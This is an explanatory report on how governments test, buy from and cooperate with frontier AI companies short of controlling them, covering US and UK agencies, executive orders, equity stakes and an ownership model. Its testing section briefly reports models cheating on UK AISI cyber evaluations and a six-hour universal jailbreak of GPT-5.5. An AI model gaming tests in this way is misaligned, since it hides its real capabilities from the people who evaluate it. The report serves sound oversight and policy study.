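# How governments work with frontier AI companies without controlling them: testing, procurement and trusted-partner arrangements

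## What state-industry cooperation in AI is and how it differs from state control

A small number of private companies, most of them American, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Governments want to know what a new model can do, to have some influence over how it is released to the public, and to use it in their own work. In a cooperation arrangement, the state pursues these aims through agreements with a company that stays privately owned and run. Under direct state control, the state decides what a company builds, releases and sells, either by owning the company or by giving it orders.

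Governments and frontier AI companies cooperate through testing, early access and procurement. In testing, a government body gets access to a model, often before release, and measures whether it could help someone do things like break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Early access gives selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, a model before everyone else so that they can fix weaknesses an attacker might use it to find. In procurement, governments buy models for civil servants and soldiers. These arrangements can overlap. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a memorandum between its AI testing centre and the government's central purchasing agency on evaluating models at the point of procurement, so a test may affect a purchase.

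The companies bring the models and the engineers who understand them. The state brings large contracts, legal powers, and classified knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers that companies cannot lawfully gather themselves. It can also help protect what the companies have built. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, for example, told the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on data centre security. But cooperation has drawbacks for the companies. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that firms joining the government's review of new models may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks. It added that federal systems holding so much sensitive information could become targets.

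### From purchase to ownership

Cooperation and control are the ends of a scale, and governments use several points along it at once.

| Form | What the state does | Building and release | Users and uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Buys access as other customers do | The company decides | The company sets terms; an agency can bargain over its own use |
| Voluntary agreement | Tests models, asks for time or conditions | The company decides, and may agree to wait | The company decides, and may agree to serve some partners first |
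| Licensing | Forbids release without a permit | The company builds; the state can block release | The state can attach conditions to the permit |
| Compulsion | Orders a company to do or stop a particular thing | The state decides as far as the order reaches | The state decides as far as the order reaches |
| Ownership | Holds some or all of the company | The state decides if its stake carries control | The state decides if its stake carries control |

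Most of the US arrangement falls in the second row. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that companies should have somewhere to get a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, took the same approach. It makes it US policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service read the order as stopping short of formal licensing or compulsory clearance.

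US federal licensing of frontier models was still only a proposal in mid-2026. One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Such a requirement amounts to licensing only if a bad result can stop the release.

Examples of government compulsion are easier to find. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. This requirement left every decision about the models with the companies. The Trump administration went further in 2026 when it required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

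A government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat. A licensing agency that owns no shares could have more say over a company's products than such a shareholder.

### Telling where a case falls

Whatever an arrangement is called, whether it is cooperation or state control depends on who makes four decisions: what the company builds, when it releases the product, who may use it, and for what. If the company makes all four, the arrangement is cooperation, even if officials attend its meetings. If the state has the final say on any of them, it controls that part of the business. A company can therefore be free to choose what it builds while the state decides when the company can release it.

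Executive Order 14409, for example, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A developer that agrees accepts a delay, but it chose what to build and may decline the review, so on paper all four decisions remain with the company. The same is true of the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, a pledge on internal controls and outside audits that the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking the pledge and reported that companies appeared able to choose their own evaluators.

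Procurement is a little harder to distinguish from control, because a government that buys a model will want a say in how it can use that model, as large customers do. An agency that insists on wide freedom for its own use is negotiating its own contract. Control begins when the state also decides what the company may sell to others.

The test covers formal rights but largely misses pressure. The state that asks for a favour is also a very large customer and has powers it could use against a company that refuses, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026 showed. The test therefore needs a fifth question, about what happens to a company that says no. If the company would lose only one contract, the agreement is still voluntary in the ordinary sense, but if refusal would endanger the rest of its business, the arrangement is closer to compulsion than its wording suggests.

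### The main bodies

No single US agency runs all three channels: testing, procurement and trusted-partner arrangements. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the companies' main point of contact for testing. NIST's description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its role to voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, focused mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

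The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, handles the classified side. Under Executive Order 14409, it leads the work on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and its director determines which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue directives that bind civilian agencies. It also helps states and infrastructure operators protect themselves.

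The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys models for military use, including on classified networks. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchasing contracts for the civilian government. It runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and use models from several companies, and has a memorandum on procurement with the testing centre.

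The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. It has carried out joint evaluations with its US counterpart, the first in 2024. Britain has few frontier developers, so the institute depends heavily on American companies' willingness to cooperate.

Several of the US bodies also test together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which began with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. An agreement with one civilian centre may therefore bring a company into contact with much of the national security establishment.

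### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included internal and external security testing before release.
- October and November 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US testing agreements, on the 29th according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release.
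- January 2025: President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the first day of the new term.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: The administration issued America's AI Action Plan, a policy agenda that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) puts at nearly a hundred federal actions. The plan gave CAISI the task of working with leading American developers.
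- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the government had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce secretary's directives.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities.
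- 5 June 2026: National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.
- 29 September 2026: Company heads signed the Joint Commitment, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs named by Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

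The voluntary testing agreements of 2024 lasted longer than the executive order under which the institute began, even though either side could leave. Both companies kept working with the same office through changes of president and of the office's name, though the government did reopen the agreements' terms. Some of the tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the order that Trump had rescinded.

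### CAISSI's names and mission

The centre has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, an agency that works on measurement and technical standards and has little history of regulating anyone. Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk, that it would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

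Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation". The list of duties supports both views. The centre kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for dangerous capabilities, but it was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and represent US interests against what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. That last duty is advocacy for American industry, which fits oddly with testing the industry's products. The testing continued, and Axios noted that CAISI had published an evaluation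 of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, almost certainly happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026. The likely cause was the order of 29 September, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. NIST had retitled its main AI page by the next day, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on 12 October. An earlier change, reported in ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), applied only to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that NIST renamed in May 2026. The centre itself was still called CAISI that summer. Its mission did not change with its name, and its published duties match those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

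Changes in who runs the centre have mattered more. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the post of director after four days in spring 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and that three of its senior staff would now move to the White House and report to those officials.

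By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also described concern about the centre's independence. On 24 November, however, the centre released draft guidance for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure what a model adds to what a person could do without it. Guidance on method is useful to other testers, but it does not give the public the centre's findings on any particular company's model. A company that shares an unreleased model with CAISSI on these terms should expect the White House, as well as NIST's scientists, to have an interest in the result.

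## Choosing between cooperation, regulation and ownership

A government may want to get information about a model, influence its release, or use it. Each goal calls for different instruments, and taking over the company is an expensive way to achieve any of them.

Information is the easiest thing for a government to get from a frontier AI company. For an evaluation agreement, the state needs a team of testers and some computing power, and the company gives up staff time and some secrecy. However, the company can withdraw from the agreement. A law that makes developers report their test results removes that option, but legislators then have to decide in advance what the reports must contain, and the important question may change within a year.

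A company gives up more when it lets the government influence a release, because a delay can let competitors catch up. A voluntary wait therefore has to be short, like the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. A licensing requirement can impose a longer wait, but the state then has to run a permit office that keeps up with the industry, and developers of harmless models may have to wait for permits too. The state would also have a say over releases if it could acquire a large enough block of voting shares.

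A state can buy access to a model, but it then depends on a supplier that may change or withdraw the product. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the US national security memorandum of June 2026 addresses this risk by requiring contracts that bar companies from disabling or materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and by directing agencies to get models from several suppliers. A small shareholding would add little, since a government that owns a tenth of a company still has to buy the product.

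### When a contract is not enough

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a general economic account of when a state should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, with prisons as the main example. If the state could write a contract that covered everything, the paper argues, it would get the same result either way, because it could hold an employee and a contractor to the same terms. But real contracts have gaps. A prison contract, for example, can't list every way of saving money on guards. Whoever owns the prison decides what to do in cases the contract doesn't cover, a power economists call residual control rights.

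In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which saves c but lowers quality by b. The manager can also put effort into improving quality, which raises it by β. The government and the manager can both see these results, but neither can prove them to a court. Each unit of effort costs one, and c′, b′ and β′ are the amounts that one more unit of effort adds to c, b and β.

- For society, the right amount of cost cutting is where c′ − b′ = 1, and the right amount of quality improvement is where β′ = 1.
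- A private owner keeps cutting costs until c′ = 1, because the lost quality falls on the government. The same owner stops improving quality at ½β′ = 1, because the government has to agree to pay for an improvement and the two sides split the gain.
- A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so the lost quality counts. But the manager gets at most half of the gain, and less if the government could carry out the idea with someone else in the job.

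Private owners therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little, while public managers do too little of both. In the model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues found that public ownership is clearly better when the quality lost through cost cutting is worth nearly as much as the money saved, provided that either quality improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as private ones.

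Frontier AI seems to meet only half of that test. Skipping safety work could easily do more harm than the money saved is worth, which favours public ownership. But the industry depends on improvement, and the people who make the improvements can leave. Their ability to leave matters in the wider theory too, since Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains that if an asset is productive only with one party, that party should own it. A government that took over a company and lost its researchers would own a model that it could run but might struggle to improve.

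### A worked example

Suppose a company can do some safety work before a release. The work costs the company 10 and spares the public harm worth 40, for a net gain of 30. Assume also that nobody outside the company can ever confirm whether it did the work, which is a stricter assumption than Hart and colleagues make, and leave aside the company's reputation and conscience.

The company skips the work because it would pay the cost of 10 and other people would get the benefit of 40. A bonus of 20 doesn't help, because the company can collect it and still skip the work. A law that requires the work fails for the same reason.

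Ownership can change the result, because the managers now need the state's approval to drop the work. The state then gains the 30, minus whatever it loses elsewhere through slower research or departing engineers. This assumes that officials inside the company can see what its staff are doing, which is not guaranteed.

If we add a test that costs the state 3 and always catches skipped work, the state can pay the company for passing the test rather than for promising to do the work. The table compares each arrangement with a private company that skips the work.

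| Arrangement | Company | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, no test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private company, test that always catches skipped work, 15 paid for a pass | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| Private company, test that catches it half the time, 22 paid for a pass | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| State ownership, with 10 lost elsewhere | none (state-owned) | 20 | 20 |

Testing can provide most of the gain without a takeover. Ownership would do better only if the state lost less than 3 elsewhere as a result.

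Who gets the gain depends on how accurate the test is. If the test catches skipped work only half the time, a payment of 15 is too small, because the company earns 5 by doing the work and an average of 7.5 by skipping it. The payment has to exceed 10 divided by the chance of being caught, which is 20 in this case. A test that catches one case in five would need a payment above 50, which is more than the work is worth.

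The argument depends on two conditions. First, the test result must have consequences for the company, such as a payment, a contract or permission to release; otherwise, the company's incentives don't change. Second, the test must measure the safety that the public cares about. Hart and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showing that a strong incentive to pursue one goal can lead people to neglect others. A developer rewarded for passing a cyber test may put less effort into risks that nobody tests.

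### Is a state takeover coming anyway?

Some writers think governments will not have this choice for long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would soon organise something like a Manhattan Project for AI. His prediction depends on two assumptions, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is only a few years away and that it will decide which country is militarily dominant. If both are true, a government is very unlikely to leave the development of superintelligence to start-ups.

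A government that accepted both premises could still choose not to nationalise any company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes to a national project: taking over the developers, building a separate government project, or forming a public-private partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers the partnership more likely, because the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades and would want companies to take part willingly.

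Supporters of the rival idea of soft nationalisation expect government control to grow piece by piece. The state can take partial control in many ways, such as overseeing a company's operations, limiting its customers, vetting its staff, setting security rules, controlling computing power, and holding shares. Supporters expect Washington to use more of these methods as its security worries grow, and to turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort. They assume the government wants particular kinds of control, mostly over military and cyber uses, and can get them without buying companies worth trillions of dollars. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly concludes from the history of nuclear technology that governments end up controlling strategic uses and do not need to own the underlying science.

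This forecast fits 2025 and 2026 fairly well. The Trump administration began by removing rules, then added voluntary reviews, contract terms and, in June 2026, export controls on two Anthropic models. Fudan University expected this state-centred direction to continue, though not necessarily as a general tightening of regulation. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, since almost any government action counts as another lever. It may also fail in the case that matters most. The legal and financial obstacles to nationalisation look large to a moderately worried government, but one that believed superintelligence was months away might well find a way around them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that existing emergency powers could achieve much the same result as nationalisation without a formal change of ownership.

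So the two forecasts differ mostly in how frightened they expect the government to become, and how quickly. Two years of partial measures are not enough to show which is right. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise says the outcome in the United States and China depends on how each government sees the risk and on leaps in AI development.

### Should the state take over?

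*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examined whether a government takeover would be a good idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It found the overall balance very unclear but leaned against centralising, because a single project would concentrate too much power. A single Western project would have fewer rivals to race against, which might leave more time for safety. But teams inside one project can race too, regulation can slow a race between several projects, and competition sometimes pushes companies to be safer.

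Hart and colleagues' main model leaves this danger out because it assumes a government that wants what the public wants. When they relaxed that assumption, they found that politicians who take bribes would privatise too much, while politicians who hand out jobs to their supporters would keep too much in public hands. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the much larger worry that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

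Another Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, nevertheless tentatively favours a form of centralisation. It compares a project run by several countries with regulated private companies. The international project might be more secure and reduce racing, but it risks less innovation and more abuse of power. The two positions are compatible if sharing control among several states makes abuse harder, which depends on the partners having real voting power.

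People who want nationalisation reply that a few unelected company owners already hold concentrated power. Ackerman made this case in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and called AI a weapon of mass destruction. The argument is stronger as a criticism of the companies than as a case for nationalising them, which depends on the officials who took over being more accountable to the public than the owners are.

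Adam Thierer defended private development in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that under state ownership officials would pick the firms and technical solutions instead. He applied this argument to equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as outright ownership, and preferred broad taxes and generally applicable rules. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In *Who should own AI?* (2026), Khanna wanted the state to act as a referee and set up places where companies can test new tools.

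Competition works best when customers can judge what they are buying. Hart and colleagues showed that private supply can then be fully efficient, because a supplier who cuts quality has to accept a lower price. A business that buys a coding model can see whether the code runs, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone attack a hospital. Competition may therefore improve nearly everything about a model except its safeguards against the misuse that worries governments most, and defenders of markets still need an independent party to check those safeguards.

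Supporters of binding law want that referee to have statutory powers. They argue that softer arrangements are too easily undone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, and a new president removed it. A statute is harder to repeal and also applies to companies that would not volunteer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes pairing national regulation with international institutions modelled on those for nuclear technology.

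But regulation also has the problem of incomplete contracts. Hart and colleagues note in a footnote that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test, filed a report or secured its model, but can't easily check whether its engineers tried hard to find a flaw. Law works best when it makes companies submit to good tests and attaches consequences to the results, so a country that wants binding rules still has to build the ability to measure. Agreements can help it learn what to measure before it legislates.

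### Shares without control, and control without shares

Equity stakes look like a middle way between regulation and ownership. The United States has taken several since 2025. Intel gave the government a stake in return for grants, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick negotiated others in critical mineral suppliers, according to Semafor. The Intel stake came without a board seat, so it is an investment that leaves the company in control.

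OpenAI pitched a public stake in AI to the administration in 2025. By July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease pressure over model risks and over who profits from AI.

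Executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly to the idea, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had not held talks with the White House about a government stake. The administration had not decided what to do with the shares. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund.

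Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, goes much further. It would impose a one-time tax of 50%, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions it considers harmful, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). With half of the votes, the commission could stop anything that needs a majority. Munis (2026) reports in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Altman told Sanders the public should have equity, but not 50%. Munis thought the bill unlikely to become law.

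Of the two proposals, only the bill is designed to give the state control. A 5% holding with ordinary votes would leave all the important decisions with the company, while half of the votes could give the state a veto over what the company builds and releases. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) instead contrasted the voluntary stakes President Trump was discussing with Sanders's compulsory tax. That contrast weakens if a company offers shares while the government is restricting its sales. Semafor suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards public equity.

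A stake is an awkward way to share wealth because the companies pay out little or nothing. Sanders's fund would need to distribute 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion a year, to send each American about $1,000. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and it compared a stake in such a company to a bailout. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor not to expect normal dividends for a very long time. The government could sell shares to raise money, but it would lose the votes attached to them.

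A stake could also change how the government behaves. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren is concerned that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a powerful incentive to rescue the company. The stake could also affect testing, because officials would have a reason to hope for good results if bad ones would lower the value of the government's shares. The company's rivals would then have a reason to doubt any good result.

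Chinese special management shares show that a state can influence a company with little equity if the shareholder agreement gives it the right powers. A state-backed investor typically takes about 1% of an internet company's main domestic subsidiary, along with rights that an ordinary 1% holder would not get, such as a board seat or a say over content. In 2021 one such investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. One director can't outvote the other two, so the state's formal power depends on any veto attached to the shares, and its informal power depends on what happens to a company that ignores its director. Still, the 1% stake comes with a board seat, which Washington's 10% stake in Intel does not.

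### Building the state's own laboratory

A government can also spend its money on people who understand the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department that would test AI systems for security risks, study how to measure them, and advise on standards and export controls. It would work alongside the department's existing testing centre, then called CAISI.

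The main obstacle the proposed laboratory addresses is pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times that cap or more. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. It could pay more than the civil service and offer researchers the freedom to publish, though probably not the wealth that shares in a successful AI company can bring.

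The proposal is cheap by industry standards. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. The laboratory would avoid the largest expense, training, by studying models that others have already trained. A government that built its own frontier model would have to pay for training and would compete with the companies whose cooperation it needs.

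Setting up a centre of this kind has recently taken about 18 months, which is a long time in AI. Poor oversight by the sponsor can also undermine a centre. The Energy Department tightened its oversight of its own centres after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. An outside operator would give researchers some distance from politics, although the sponsor would still control the budget. That distance matters more after the turnover of directors at CAISI in 2026 and the reported move of its senior staff to the White House.

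Funding a laboratory would make the test in the worked example more accurate. This is useful whether the government later regulates developers, becomes a large customer or takes ownership, because in each role it needs to know what a model can do. A laboratory can study a published model on its own, but it has no automatic right to examine an unreleased one and needs the developer's agreement or a law to do so.

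## Getting frontier models tested by government

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and test it. The leading American models are closed, and before release they exist only on their developers' systems.

The United States relies on developers' consent to test frontier models early, through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships now reflect "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding, or MOU, usually records what each side intends to do without giving either much to enforce in court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American developers had now agreed to let the government see unreleased models. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement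 during an open dispute with the Defense Department, which shows that a company can work with one part of the government while fighting another.

### What the agreement covers

The US agreements provide for testing before and after a model's release. Early testing gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But developers keep adjusting a model and its filters until launch, so customers may get a different version from the one the government tested. Testing after release covers the version in use, though it may already have caused harm by then. Some models never reach the public in the form the testers see. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

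Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain uses). If a model with its safeguards in place refuses to help with an attack, the testers learn only that the safeguards worked once, not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The state needs to know what the model can do in case someone gets round the safeguards or steals the model.

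To let government testers study a model without its filters, a developer can supply a special version, as CAISI describes. Or the testers can turn off the filters themselves, which UK AISI can do as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report*. The second arrangement makes it easy to run the same model with and without its filters, but it also means that only the testers' own security prevents outsiders from getting access to the unfiltered model.

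The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Some test questions have to be secret because asking whether a model knows the hardest step in making a weapon reveals which step is hardest. CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified, so secret work has to involve other agencies. A company's engineers may not have the clearance to find out why their model did badly. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments from the classified cyber benchmark with developers and researchers (letter from Senator Budd's office, 2026), so a developer could hand over a model and learn little about the results.

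CAISI's announcement of the May 2026 agreements does not cover confidentiality, intellectual property, control over publication or exit. Anyone drafting an agreement has to settle these terms, which are the most likely to cause trouble later.

| Term | What each side wants | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The company wants to protect its methods; the state wants to share findings between agencies | List the agencies that may see results, and let testers use the model without holding a copy |
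| Intellectual property | The company wants to keep its model; the state wants to keep its test questions, which lose their value if a model trains on them | Each side keeps what it brought, and the company agrees not to train on the tests |
| Publication | The company wants to avoid bad publicity; the state may want to warn users or to keep a finding secret | The company gets a fixed time to correct errors and remove trade secrets, but no veto; the state gives a reason for withholding a result |
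| Harm to outsiders | Neither side wants to pay for damage that a model does during a test | Agree on containment rules before testing, and on who pays if they fail |
| Exit | Both want to be free to leave | A notice period, with rules on deleting models and keeping results |

The terms for leaving a voluntary testing agreement matter less than they seem to, since a company can stop supplying new models anyway. But an exit clause can protect the work already done, so that a company can't withdraw an awkward result by leaving.

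### What the companies get in return

Companies get free testing from people whose expertise they can't hire. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports, for example, that in Anthropic's earlier work with the centre, testers found ways round its models' safety mechanisms and the company then fixed the weaknesses. One main contact for testing may also save a company from dealing separately with every agency interested in its model.

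Companies also benefit commercially from taking part. Those that help design government tests help define what counts as a safe model. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand in a security market that thrives on fear. These benefits are a fair reason to examine the results closely. A company's motives don't matter much if it repairs real flaws, but they would if it used its influence to steer testers towards risks that its models already handle well.

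SecureWorld proposed judging the centre by whether its assessments change what companies release and how they release it. That is a better measure than the count of 40 evaluations, but outsiders will struggle to apply it because most of those evaluations are not public.

### How a test works

Testers start by choosing which risks to measure. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also looks for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors in foreign models, according to NIST. Cyber is the easiest of these to score, because testers can see whether a model got into a test network. Biological and chemical tests are harder, because making a weapon to check whether it works would be dangerous. SecureWorld noted a gap in the US approach, which mostly covers software and deals less with models that manage physical equipment such as industrial controls. UK AISI has included a simulated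 control system in its tests, but according to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came before it.

Testers also need a baseline, since a score means little on its own. They can compare a model with earlier models, with skilled people, or with what a person could do without any model. UK AISI does some of this through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It sorts the exercises by the human skill they need, starting at the level of people who are not technical experts. In its April 2026 report, it plotted success rates for models going back to November 2022.

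How hard the testers try also affects the score. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A test that stops early can make a dangerous model look harmless. Models also cheat, and one that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did as well as count its successes.

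Experts test a model's safeguards separately from its abilities, by trying to get it to do what it should refuse. They need to do this on the version the public will use. UK AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept UK AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked. The public therefore had no independent evidence that the updates had fixed the problem. An agreement can address this by giving testers the right to repeat a test on the final version, and enough time to do it.

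In the United States, staff from other agencies may join an evaluation and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. This brings in specialists that a small centre could not employ, such as the Energy Department's weapons experts. It also means that more officials learn about an unreleased product, so a company will want the list of agencies in writing.

### Measuring Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public results concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without asking anyone. These results also help governments interpret tests of closed models. UK AISI explains that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Defenders therefore have some time to prepare while open models lag behind closed ones, and a government can use the length of that lag to estimate how soon an ability it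 finds in a closed model may be available to everyone.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the result on 1 May. It combined benchmark scores, plotted the best American and Chinese models by date, and found that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. It also compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on cost. DeepSeek's model was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

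In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on cost, performance, security and adoption. It later published a finding that the Chinese competitor often offered better value. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the evaluations covered different models. The second was unwelcome for a centre whose duties include promoting American technology, so it is some evidence that the testers were reporting what they measured.

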